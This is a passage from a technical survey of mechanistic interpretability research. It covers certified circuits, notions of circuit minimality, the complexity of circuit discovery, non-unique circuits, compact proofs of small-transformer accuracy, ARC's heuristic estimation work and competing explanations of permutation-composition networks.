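The sampling search was a weak baseline because it tested each circuit only on the three images in the batch, not on other inputs in the region. Its failures therefore show the danger of relying on a few examples. A search that also used adversarial attacks might have done much better with a small fraction of the verifier's computation.

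Certifying a circuit as faithful also does not guarantee that it predicts the same class as the full network. For classifiers, the tolerance applied only to the score of the correct class, which could move by 2 for digits and CIFAR-10 and by 5 for road signs, so another class could still overtake it. On digits, Hadad and colleagues also tried a criterion more closely tied to the prediction, which required the correct class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. Of the circuits from sampling, 73% met this criterion over the whole region. The certified circuits were more than twice as large, with 12.0 neurons compared with 5.2, so the similar sizes in the table partly reflect the choice of criterion.

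These results also depend on the size of the region. The table uses an ε of 0.01 for digits. At 0.05, none of the circuits from sampling passed, and the certified ones grew to an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons. For the runway network, doubling ε from 0.005 to 0.01 raised the average circuit size to 7.9 of the 8 filters. Proving that circuits this large behave like the full network explains very little, because they contain nearly all of it.

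Some of the additional components may only handle noise. For one image of a bird, the certified circuit had a first-layer filter that the circuit found by sampling lacked. It was the only first-layer filter in the certified circuit to respond positively to the area below the bird, where an adversarial change to the image was concentrated. Hadad and colleagues tentatively suggest that the filter stabilises the signal there. If so, it helps explain how the network handles altered images, but it may have little to do with recognising birds.

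### Patches that are too realistic

In the patching experiments, 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean patching stayed within tolerance for every patch from the region. Finding certified circuits took from 3 minutes for the runway network to 90 minutes for the CIFAR-10 network, where the circuits kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters.

On digits, the certified circuits had 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 for zero patching and 19.2 for mean patching. They were probably smaller because the patches came from images very similar to x. A neuron outside the circuit then keeps almost the same activation, so it still passes on most of what it computed about x. With a smaller region (ε = 0.005), the circuits shrank to 11.3 neurons, and with a larger one (0.05) they grew to 23.2. If the region contained only x itself, every patch would equal the original activation and the empty circuit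 would pass. In a later experiment that varied images and patches together, the search once returned an empty circuit, which Hadad and colleagues excluded.

A patching certificate over a small region shows that small variations in the components outside the circuit don't matter, but not that the network could work without those components.

### Four notions of minimality

Researchers generally prefer smaller circuits, but "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two binary inputs and six components. It combines the components' outputs with XOR, which returns 1 when an odd number of them are 1.

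| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| v1 | x2 |
| v2 and v3 | x1 |
| v4 and v5 | x1 XOR x2 |
| v6 | 0 |

The two copies of x1 cancel, as do v4 and v5, so the network returns x2. A circuit is faithful here if it also returns x2 for all four inputs when the other components are set to 0. From weakest to strongest, the notions are:

- **Quasi-minimal:** removing at least one of the components breaks the circuit. An example is {v1, v6}, which needs v1 but not v6.
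- **Locally minimal:** removing any single component breaks it. This is true of {v1, v2, v3}, although removing v2 and v3 together leaves {v1}, which is faithful.
- **Subset-minimal:** no proper subset is faithful. The circuit {v2, v4} qualifies, since x1 XOR (x1 XOR x2) equals x2 and neither component is enough alone.
- **Cardinally minimal:** no faithful circuit has fewer components. Only {v1} meets this standard.

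The paper presents {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} as only quasi-minimal, but the circuit is also locally minimal, because removing any one of its five parts changes the output for some input. A locally minimal circuit can therefore be five times as large as the smallest one. The one-at-a-time search stops at this circuit whatever order it uses, because once it has removed v6, it cannot remove any other single part.

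Stronger notions of minimality take more checks. For a network with n components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about log₂ n checks, and a single pass of the usual search takes n. Guaranteeing local minimality requires repeating the pass until no remaining component can be removed, which can take up to n(n + 1)/2 checks. For 34 neurons, these counts are roughly 6, 34 and up to 595.

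### Monotonicity and blocking sets

The search gets stuck because faithfulness under zero patching is not monotonic, so adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. For example, {v1} is faithful, but {v1, v2} is not, because it returns x1 XOR x2. If the test is monotonic, a single pass always ends at a subset-minimal circuit, as it does with features.

Hadad and colleagues prove that a test is monotonic under two conditions. First, the test must vary both the image and the patches, and its patching region must include the whole input region. Second, the possible activations must be closed under concatenation. This means that if some components take their values from one input and the rest from another, a single input in the region must produce the same combination.

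The proof compares the cases in which each circuit must hold. When a component joins the circuit, it takes its value on the actual image. That image is also in the patching region, and closure allows the component's value on it to be combined with patches from any other image. The smaller circuit's guarantee therefore already covers every case for the larger circuit.

The XOR network fails the closure condition because v2 and v3 are always equal, so no input makes one of them 0 and the other 1. If patches could mix values this way, the circuit {v1} would no longer be faithful, since v2 and v3 might no longer cancel. Every faithful circuit would have to include v1 to v5. The circuit {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} is therefore the smallest faithful circuit if such patches are allowed, but five times as large as {v1}, which is also faithful, if they are not.

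Closure is a strong condition for a trained network, because neurons that read the same pixels rarely vary independently. In the experiments, all the patches in each case came from a single image. The paper reports no check that the digit network satisfied closure, so it is unclear whether the minimality theorems apply to the circuits found.

Monotonicity also allows a search for the smallest circuit. A blocking set is a set of components whose removal breaks every circuit. If the test is monotonic, a set is blocking whenever removing it breaks the full network. The hitting-set duality for features then carries over to components, so a smallest hitting set, meaning a smallest set that shares a component with every blocking set, is a smallest circuit. The algorithm looks for blocking sets by removing each component alone, then each pair, and so on. The size of a smallest hitting set for the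 blocking sets found so far is a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. If this hitting set also passes the verifier, it is a smallest circuit.

Hadad and colleagues tried this on 50 digit images, removing up to three neurons, which took thousands of checks per image. The circuits from the one-at-a-time search were never smaller than the bound, and some matched it.

Without monotonicity, a match between the lower bound and the size of the circuit found does not prove that the circuit is the smallest possible. In the XOR network with zero patching, removing any one of v1 to v5 breaks the full network. The algorithm would count each of them as a blocking set and give a lower bound of five, although {v1} is faithful. The one-at-a-time search also stops at five components, so its result would match the incorrect bound.

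### How hard it is to find a small circuit

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) classifies the complexity of many versions of the circuit discovery problem for fully connected networks. Deciding whether a circuit of at most k neurons reproduces the network's output on one given input is NP-complete. If the circuit has to match on all inputs, the problem is Σ2P-complete, as is finding the smallest sufficient set of features.

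Even the version for one input is intractable in the worst case. It remains intractable for shallow networks, and Adolfi and colleagues ruled out efficient algorithms for several kinds of approximate answer. Counting the faithful circuits for one input is #P-complete, but finding a quasi-minimal circuit for one input takes polynomial time. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether a subset-minimal circuit of any size can also be found in polynomial time.

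Adolfi and colleagues use these results to explain why popular methods perform unevenly. ACDC, an automated method that removes connections with little effect on the output, runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard versions of the circuit-finding problem. It is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can include many unnecessary parts and may fail on new inputs. This explanation is plausible but rests on worst-case results. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, though they think the evidence so far is against this.

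### Many circuits for one behaviour

Finding the smallest circuit would not be enough to determine how a network works. The six components of the XOR network have 64 subsets, and 16 of them are faithful with zero patching. Five of these are subset-minimal, namely {v1} and the four pairs that combine v2 or v3 with v4 or v5. They use different algorithms; for example, {v1} copies x2, while {v2, v4} recovers x2 by cancelling x1 out of x1 XOR x2.

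Two accounts of how the network computes its output are equally true. In the first, the network copies x2 through v1 while the other components cancel. In the second, v2 and v4 produce the output, while v1, v3, v5 and v6 cancel and contribute nothing. The only reason to prefer the first account is that it has fewer parts. Neither account includes the fact that, in the full network, flipping the value of any of the six components flips the output.

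The smallest circuit may not be unique. For example, in a network that computes a − b + c, the one-component circuits {a} and {c} both match the full network on inputs between 0 and 1, but only {c} also matches it on negative inputs.

Méloux and colleagues studied this problem in 2025 by listing every candidate explanation of small networks trained on toy tasks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that they found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several interpretations of a single circuit. Someone could therefore find the right circuit and still be wrong about the algorithm it runs. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, exhaustive studies of this kind also find many incompatible explanations for random networks.

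*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that the same thing happens in large language models and proves that circuits with little overlap can be equally faithful to one task. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with the size of a model that many different sets of connections must add up to nearly the same result. If the model's answer scores clearly higher than the alternatives, these small differences do not change it. The theorem does not establish how often a search would find such circuits.

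### Replies to the problem of non-uniqueness

One reply is that circuits with different parts may still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, and the researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but connections found for one frequency group also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to use two separate rules, and the tests distinguished them.

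This is good evidence that different circuit diagrams can describe the same mechanism, at least for one simple task. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models and found that alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

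Another response to non-uniqueness is to test the network more stringently. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes of non-uniqueness. In underspecification, the data are too limited to choose between explanations, and a preference for simple ones can help. In overdetermination, the network has several pathways that are each sufficient, and choosing the smallest leaves the others out. More targeted interventions work better in the second case. This holds in the XOR network, where allowing mixed patches reduces the five subset-minimal circuits to one, although that circuit contains five of the six components.

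*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a more modest, pragmatic view in which a circuit is a useful model for answering particular questions about a network. A certificate fits this view well because a proof that {v2, v4} returns the same output as the network remains true even if many other circuits do the same, although it does not justify calling that circuit "the mechanism".

### How far certificates reach in language models

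As of August 2026, methods that verify circuits or use them in proofs still worked only on small models because they were difficult to scale to modern transformers, according to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026). The best-known certificates for circuits in a language model, from *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), instead guarantee that a circuit would stay the same if the examples used to find it changed slightly.

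They run an existing search on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and keep only components that it selects consistently. If each example has a probability p of being left out and a component must appear in more than a share τ of the subsets, its place in the circuit is guaranteed under

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

additions, deletions or replacements of examples. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, their usual settings for images, r is 1. With larger sets of examples, they reached 59. The guarantees hold with 99.9% confidence.

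The method worked on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. On a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name, the certified circuit used 12.9% of the connections and the uncertified one used 30%, both with 100% accuracy. That accuracy was measured on a sample of prompts and is not formally guaranteed.

Anani and colleagues conclude that their circuits provably reflect the concept instead of quirks of the dataset, but the proof only covers stability, as with their certified attribution maps. Their results for image classifiers show the difference between a stable circuit and a faithful one. On a set of unusually difficult photos, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits were right 94% of the time. They tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that always answered "crocodile" would have scored 100%. Also,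 a circuit that correctly classifies images the network gets wrong is a poor description of what the network does with those images.

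## Proving the accuracy of a small transformer from an explanation of it

Certificates for circuits cover small regions around a few inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead proved how often a network is right over all its possible inputs, using an explanation of the network to shorten the proof.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, from different random seeds. Each had a single layer with one attention head. The networks take four whole numbers from 0 to 63, called tokens, and score each of the 64 possible answers. The correct answer is the largest of the four numbers. Each network was trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible ones. Their mean accuracy over all sequences was 0.9992, so the average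 network gets about 13,000 of them wrong.

### How the networks find the largest number

An attention head takes a weighted average. Each token gets an attention score, and its weight is e raised to the power of that score, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all four tokens. Each token then raises or lowers the 64 answer scores in proportion to its weight. The last token also affects the answer scores through a direct path that bypasses attention.

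Gross and colleagues worked out the mechanism by examining the weights of one network, then checked it with summary statistics on all 151. The attention score rises by an average of 1.236 for each step up in a token's value, almost regardless of the last token. A token therefore gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller number would. Each token mainly raises the score of the answer equal to itself, so the network copies whatever it attends to. The order of the tokens and the direct path have little effect. When the researchers zeroed the order-dependent part of the attention scores, mean accuracy was 0.9993.

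In the sequence (10, 40, 41, 12), these averages give 41 about 77% of the weight and 40 about 23%. If the other three tokens are all 40, the share of 41 drops to 53%, which makes such sequences the hardest. Copying is also unreliable for tokens below about 7, but this rarely matters because only about 0.01% of sequences consist entirely of such tokens.

### From an explanation to a proof

The theorem to prove is that a particular network's accuracy is at least b. The proof consists of a program that calculates b from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any network with this architecture, the program never returns a number above the true accuracy. Running the program on a network completes the proof, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

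The explanation determines how the program simplifies the network. For everything the explanation leaves out, the program assumes the values that would most favor a wrong answer, and it counts only the inputs that the network would still get right. This is a worst-case version of patching. If the explanation is wrong about a network, the bound on the network's accuracy will be low but still valid.

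Without an explanation, the program has to run the network on all 16.8 million sequences. This takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations and gives the exact accuracy.

A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention adds up separate contributions. Take the sequence (10, 25, 50, 30), in which the largest token is 50 and the last is 30. The network gives a wrong answer only if the other tokens' weighted contributions favour that answer strongly enough to outweigh those of 50. If we replace whichever of 10 and 25 favours the wrong answer less with a second copy of the other, the total can only shift towards the wrong answer. So if the network is right on both (10, 10, 50, 30) and (25, 25, 50, 30), it is also right on the original sequence. This argument ignores the small effects of token order, which the program accounts for by assuming the worst order.

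The program therefore needs to consider only the largest token, the last token, one other token and how many times that other token appears. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, or 34 million, and proves an average accuracy of at least 0.953.

The reduction in computation is greater for longer sequences. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, checking every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. The cubic proof takes 2²⁹, runs in under two minutes and gives an average lower bound on accuracy of 0.884. The networks' true accuracy, estimated from samples, is around 0.995.

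### Shorter proofs with weaker bounds

To shorten the proof further, the program must avoid checking every combination of three tokens. Large tokens get most of the weight, so the program can group all tokens that are at least a chosen gap below the largest one and assume that each does as much harm as the worst of them. It counts a sequence as wrong if any token falls inside the gap. With a gap of 5 throughout, only 77% of sequences would have no token inside it, so the bound could not exceed 0.77 even for a perfect network.

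The program also has to combine worst cases that it calculated separately. Suppose the correct answer's lead over a rival is f(x, y) + g(y, z), and the program has enough compute to consider only two variables at a time. Adding the minimum of f to the minimum of g gives a valid lower bound, but the two minimums may occur at different values of y, and a real input has only one value of y. In the following example, y and z can each take two values.

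| | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest f over all x | 0 | 12 |
| g when z = 1 | 9 | −3 |
| g when z = 2 | 11 | 3 |
| Mean of g over z | 10 | 0 |

The true minimum of the sum is 9, so the model always gives the correct answer. Adding the separate minimums gives 0 − 3 = −3, and the program would have to count the answer as possibly wrong. The "mean+diff" trick moves the mean of g into the first term. The sum of f and this mean has a minimum of 10, and g is never more than 3 below its mean, so the new bound is 10 − 3 = 7. This is below 9 but enough to prove that the answer is right.

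The trick works well when g depends almost entirely on y rather than z. The explanation of the network shows where this holds. For example, the direct path has nearly the same effect whatever the last token is.

The next table shows the average results for the main types of proof. Gross and colleagues tried 102 variants in total.

| Proof | Accuracy bound | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
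| Check every input | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 0.953 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff trick | 0.349 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention | 0.675 | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention and direct path | 0.610 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Quadratic attention | 0.316 | 2²¹ | 2¹² |
| Quadratic attention and direct path | 0.283 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

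The simplified versions replace a 64 by 64 table of attention scores, or of direct effects, with one or two simple patterns and a bound on the error. The accuracy that the program can prove depends heavily on how it bounds this error. Only differences between answer scores affect the prediction. With only the direct path simplified, a bound that uses this fact certified an accuracy of 0.633, while a standard bound on the size of the error certified only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences.

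The quadratic proofs use error bounds that take even less computation because they avoid some matrix multiplications. For networks this small, the reduction disappears when the operation counts are rounded to the nearest power of two, and the accuracy bound is less than half that of the sub-cubic proof. The quadratic proofs would be worthwhile only for larger networks, if at all.

### Whether better explanations give better proofs

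The unexplained dimensions in the table are the numbers that a proof has to look up because the explanation does not determine them. Checking every input means looking up 64 answer scores for each of 2²⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ numbers in total. The cubic proof uses three 64-by-64 tables and two 4-by-64 tables, which together contain 12,800 numbers (2¹⁴ to the nearest power of two). Approximating the attention table as the product of one column and one row replaces its 4,096 numbers with 128.

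Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tend to have fewer unexplained dimensions, and they take this as evidence that short proofs require understanding. Part of the correlation is automatic, because a program that looks up more numbers also has to do more arithmetic. Their failure to shorten the part of the proof about copying is more informative. The network has only 32 internal dimensions for 64 tokens, yet it copies nearly all of them correctly. "It copies the token" describes this result without explaining how it is possible, so the program has to multiply out the whole table.

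They also tested whether more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. They compared networks using the same type of proof, which keeps the proof length constant. Comparing different types of proof would be misleading, because proofs that use more of the explanation generally have worse bounds, as each simplification loses some information. The proofs in this test assume that the attention scores follow a single pattern, which is more accurate for some networks than for others. We can measure how accurate it is by dividing the strength of the main pattern by that of the next strongest. This ratio averaged about 620, with a standard deviation of 130.

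Networks with higher ratios had tighter bounds. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raised the bound, measured as a share of the true accuracy, by about 0.026, and the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation between networks. For longer sequences or a larger vocabulary, it accounted for between 22% and 42%. This supports the connection between faithfulness and tightness, but only for one aspect of one mechanism in very similar networks.

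### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle to longer chains of reasoning is that a proof must allow for the worst way errors could combine. A hundred independent errors of +1 or −1 typically add up to about 10, because most of them cancel, but a proof must allow for 100 unless it can rule out that they all have the same sign. If each of three steps in a network makes the bound ten times too loose, the final bound is a thousand times too loose.

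This happened even in a one-layer network. The attention table is the product of four matrices, and a single pattern approximates it well. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed worst-case errors, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound trivial. They avoided a trivial bound only by doing more of the multiplication.

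"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" speculates that there is often no short, understandable reason why errors fail to build up in neural networks. If so, an explanation could identify everything important about a network and still give a useless bound on its accuracy. A low bound would then be poor evidence against the explanation, which might be missing only the fact that thousands of small errors happen to cancel.

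Gross and colleagues treat the network's arithmetic as exact in their proofs and leave the effect of rounding to future work. They also acknowledge that the proofs did not lead to any qualitatively new insights about the networks.

### Estimates instead of proofs

One response is to estimate how errors normally combine instead of bounding the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, calls this a heuristic argument. Such an argument treats quantities as unrelated unless there is a known reason not to. For the hundred errors above, the estimated total would be around 10. The estimate can be wrong, so it does not certify anything.

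A heuristic argument also differs from sampling. Suppose a preliminary analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred test inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) argues that an estimate based on the network's structure should change only for the hundred inputs tested, because nothing yet connects them to the rest. If each input consists of n yes-or-no features, there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, so the new estimate is 100/2ⁿ. If the network does always output 1, the estimator needs an explanation of why before it can give an estimate of 1.

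Using structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed for an estimate. If a failure requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million, we can multiply the probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling whole failures would take about 10¹⁸ samples, while estimating each event separately takes about three million in total.

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every architecture has an estimator that, given a suitable explanation of the network, is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights and need not be understandable to people. The estimator must do well on average over many randomly chosen questions, so that an explanation can't simply state the answer. In 2025, ARC reported a method for estimating the size of an intersection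 of random regions, a probable method for random networks, and partial progress on networks with one trained layer.

Trained networks are much harder. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) describes tiny recurrent networks, which read a sequence one number at a time, trained to find the position of the second-largest number:

| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
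| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | Complete, and much cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less complete, and roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Incomplete, with no adequate estimate of accuracy |

In the 432-parameter network, the researchers identified what 5 of the 16 neurons approximately compute. For example, one neuron tracks the largest number before the most recent one. But most of the other neurons have denser connections, and the researchers did not account for the approximation errors, which are larger for more complex neurons. They could build a larger network by hand that used the same idea and was 99% accurate, but this did not explain the trained network's accuracy.

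ARC also has a stricter test of whether an explanation is complete, called surprise accounting. It counts the bits in every fact about the weights that the explanation requires checking, and adds any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy. An explanation is complete if the total is no more than the number of bits that training used to select the network. For the 10-parameter network, checking signs and sizes took 14 bits, comparing coefficients took 4, and confirming two near-equalities took 22. The total of about 40 is plausibly what training used. The test penalises long lists of special cases, even if every item is true.

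In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) achieved ARC's goal for one class of untrained networks. Their method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates approximate averages and correlations for each layer in turn, without running the network on any input. They proved that, for networks with n neurons per layer, the method can be n times faster than sampling at the same error, up to a constant factor. The theorem applies when the depth is fixed, the required error is small enough and the activation functions are polynomials. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 ReLU units, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the operations that sampling did.

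The assumption that errors are unrelated works best in networks like these, whose weights are random and independent. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) explains that training can make particular complex correlations important, and the method does not track them. AIcrowd, which runs a public contest with ARC to improve the methods, notes that they also break down as networks get deeper.

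In a personal overview of the research, also from 2026, an ARC researcher writes that they do not fully understand any non-trivial case of using learned structure to improve an estimate. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. In *returning to arc*, he says good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than training the networks.

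### Scoring an explanation by its proof

Compact proofs are limited to small networks for now, but they offer a way to compare explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) ask what makes one explanation of a network better than another. Their "explanatory virtues" framework combines four accounts from the philosophy of science. These accounts value properties such as accuracy, simplicity, success on new data, appeal to general laws, and being hard to vary (small changes to the explanation make it worse).

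The framework defines simplicity in three ways: the number of things an explanation refers to, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could produce it. These definitions can rank explanations differently. For example, an explanation that refers to only two things might need many bits to describe each.

Compact proofs use a program to turn an explanation into a bound on the network's performance. A tighter bound indicates a more accurate explanation, and a bound that takes less computation indicates a simpler one. One explanation is clearly better than another if it gives a tighter bound with the same computation or the same bound with less. By this standard, neither the cubic nor the sub-cubic proof is clearly better than the other. But the sub-cubic proof is clearly better than the quadratic ones, since its bound is more than twice as large for about the same number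 of operations.

This avoids a common problem with parsimony, because a simple but false explanation gets a poor bound instead of a good score for being short. "The network returns the largest number" is very short, but it is false for about 13,000 sequences in the average network, and the program would still have to check every input.

The score also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. The mean+diff trick raised the bound from 0.349 to 0.702 with the same number of unexplained dimensions and about the same amount of computation. A researcher who did not think of it might wrongly conclude that the explanation was poor. Comparing two explanations fairly therefore requires similar effort on both proofs.

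Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because these proofs take account of so many virtues of an explanation, but they note that nobody knows how to get useful bounds for much larger networks. Jaburi is not neutral, having written part of one of the proofs for Gross and colleagues. The strongest argument for scoring explanations this way is that researchers sometimes publish incompatible explanations of the same network, as they did for networks that multiply permutations.

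## Three explanations of networks that multiply permutations

In 2023 and 2024, three groups of researchers published different explanations of the same kind of small network trained to compose permutations. A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed number of objects, and composing two permutations means applying one after the other. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 ordered pairs to compose. The network receives a pair and scores each of the 120 possible answers.

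*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that these networks multiply matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the set-up and concluded that the networks sort permutations into sets called cosets. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found structure that both earlier papers had missed. It then tested explanations with compact proofs of accuracy, as Gross and colleagues had done for small transformers.

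### Permutations, cosets and matrices

Permutations of three objects are enough to show the ideas. We write 231 for the permutation that sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. To find the product xy, we apply y first and then x. Suppose x = 213 and y = 231. Since y sends 1 to 2 and x sends 2 to 1, the product leaves 1 in place. It sends 2 to 3 and 3 to 2, so xy = 132. The order matters, because yx = 321.

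Permutations form a group, so composing any two gives another permutation, and each one can be undone. A subgroup is a smaller collection with the same properties, such as the two permutations of three objects that leave 1 in place, 123 and 132. Composing every member of a subgroup with the same permutation gives a coset. The cosets of this subgroup sort permutations by where they send 1 or by which object they send to 1, depending on the side from which we compose. With five objects, the subgroup that leaves 1 in place has five cosets on each side, each containing 24 permutations.

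A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that composing permutations corresponds to multiplying matrices. For example, a 5 by 5 matrix can shuffle the coordinates of a vector in the same way that a permutation shuffles five objects. No shuffle changes a vector whose coordinates are all equal. Removing that direction leaves a four-dimensional representation, called the standard representation. It is irreducible, meaning that it cannot be split into smaller representations. The permutations of five objects have seven irreducible representations, including the standard one and the sign, which is +1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest.

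The networks have a single hidden layer, with 128 neurons in most of the experiments below. The score of a possible answer z is

score(z) = c(z) + Σ_i u_i(z) × max(0, l_i(x) + r_i(y)).

Each neuron i looks up one number for x and one for y, adds them, and replaces a negative sum with 0. It then raises or lowers the score of each answer according to its output weights u_i. The term c(z) is a fixed bias. An explanation has to describe the numbers that training produces and show why they lead to the right answer.

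### The matrix account

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network converts x and y into matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them to get ρ(xy), and then scores each answer z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹). For matrices that shuffle coordinates, this trace is the number of objects that xy and z send to the same place. In the three-object example, the correct answer 132 scores 3 and the other five permutations score 1 or 0.

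They examined one network in detail. Two patterns, corresponding to the sign and standard representations, explained 84.8% of the variation in its scores. The tables of numbers for x and y could have used 120 independent directions but used only 17, the number that these two representations need. Of the hidden neurons, 7 served the sign representation, 119 served the standard representation and 2 never fired. Removing the part of the activations that matched ρ(xy) for the standard representation raised the loss, the error that training minimises, from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

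This is strong evidence that representations describe what the network uses, but the account doesn't fully explain the multiplication step. Each neuron can only add two numbers and discard negative sums. Chughtai and colleagues worked out how such neurons compute a product for one-dimensional representations, such as the sign, but for the standard representation they inferred the multiplication from its result. In the neurons for the standard representation, only 11.3% of the variation matched ρ(xy), while 76.7% matched ρ(x) or ρ(y) separately.

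They also expected networks to prefer simple representations, which they measured roughly by number of dimensions. Across 50 networks, the number of dimensions only loosely predicted which representations were learned. Some networks learned five-dimensional representations although four dimensions were enough. The standard representation was also much more common than sign-standard, another four-dimensional representation, which multiplies each standard matrix by the sign of its permutation. They could not explain the difference.

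### The coset account

Stander and colleagues started from the values of individual neurons. In their 128 networks for permutations of five objects and 100 for six, the values of more than 99.2% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall. For most of these neurons, the variation within cosets was almost zero. When they removed the neurons that did not fit this pattern, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 five-object networks.

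The product xy sends 1 to 2 exactly when y sends 1 to the object that x sends to 2. A neuron can therefore check whether the product sends 1 to 2 by comparing these two objects. Cosets are useful here because each object depends only on which coset its permutation is in. In one example, the neuron assigns 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the cosets for one permutation and the same numbers with opposite signs to the cosets for the other, so the two numbers cancel when the objects match.

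If such a neuron fires, the product does not send 1 to 2, but if it does not fire, the objects may match or the sum may be negative. Stander and colleagues suggested that additional neurons with different values make up for the lost information. There are 25 statements of the form "object j goes to k", and together they identify any permutation of five objects.

They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign, and argued that the scores resemble traces only because the network counts the cosets that xy and z share. Wu and colleagues accept that neurons concentrate on cosets but point out several omissions:

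- Many choices of numbers cancel on the right coset, and some would give a network that performs badly.
- The output weights only have to be smaller on that coset than elsewhere, which leaves them largely undetermined.
- The account does not mention the bias, which is large in practice.
- A function that is constant on cosets usually combines several irreducible representations, but each neuron uses only one.

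### Vectors that permutations shuffle

The account by Wu and colleagues combines the two. In each circuit, a representation acts on a finite set of vectors by shuffling them. For the standard representation, the smallest such set has five evenly spaced vectors, one for each object. The circuit has a neuron for each ordered pair of vectors b and b′, with

l(x) = bᵀρ(x)a, r(y) = −aᵀρ(y)b′ and u(z) = −bᵀρ(z)b′,

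up to scale. The vector a is the same for all these neurons. Sometimes several neurons share the work of one pair.

For the standard representation, a amounts to one number for each object. The neuron for "1 goes to 2" subtracts the number for y(1) from the number for the object that x sends to 2. If the result is positive, the neuron lowers the score of every answer that sends 1 to 2, relative to the other answers.

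In the three-object example, let the objects have the numbers 2, 0 and −2. The table shows how strongly each of the nine neurons fires for x = 213 and y = 231.

| | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Goes to 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Goes to 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each answer's penalty is the sum of the three entries that describe it. The correct answer, 132, sends 1 to 1, 2 to 3 and 3 to 2, so its penalty is 0. The penalty is 2 for 231 and 312, and 4 for the other three answers.

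This works for every pair of inputs. Before the neurons discard negative values, the three differences for any answer add up to zero, because each object's number is added once and subtracted once. All three are zero for the correct answer, but some are nonzero for a wrong answer, so at least one must be positive and count against that answer.

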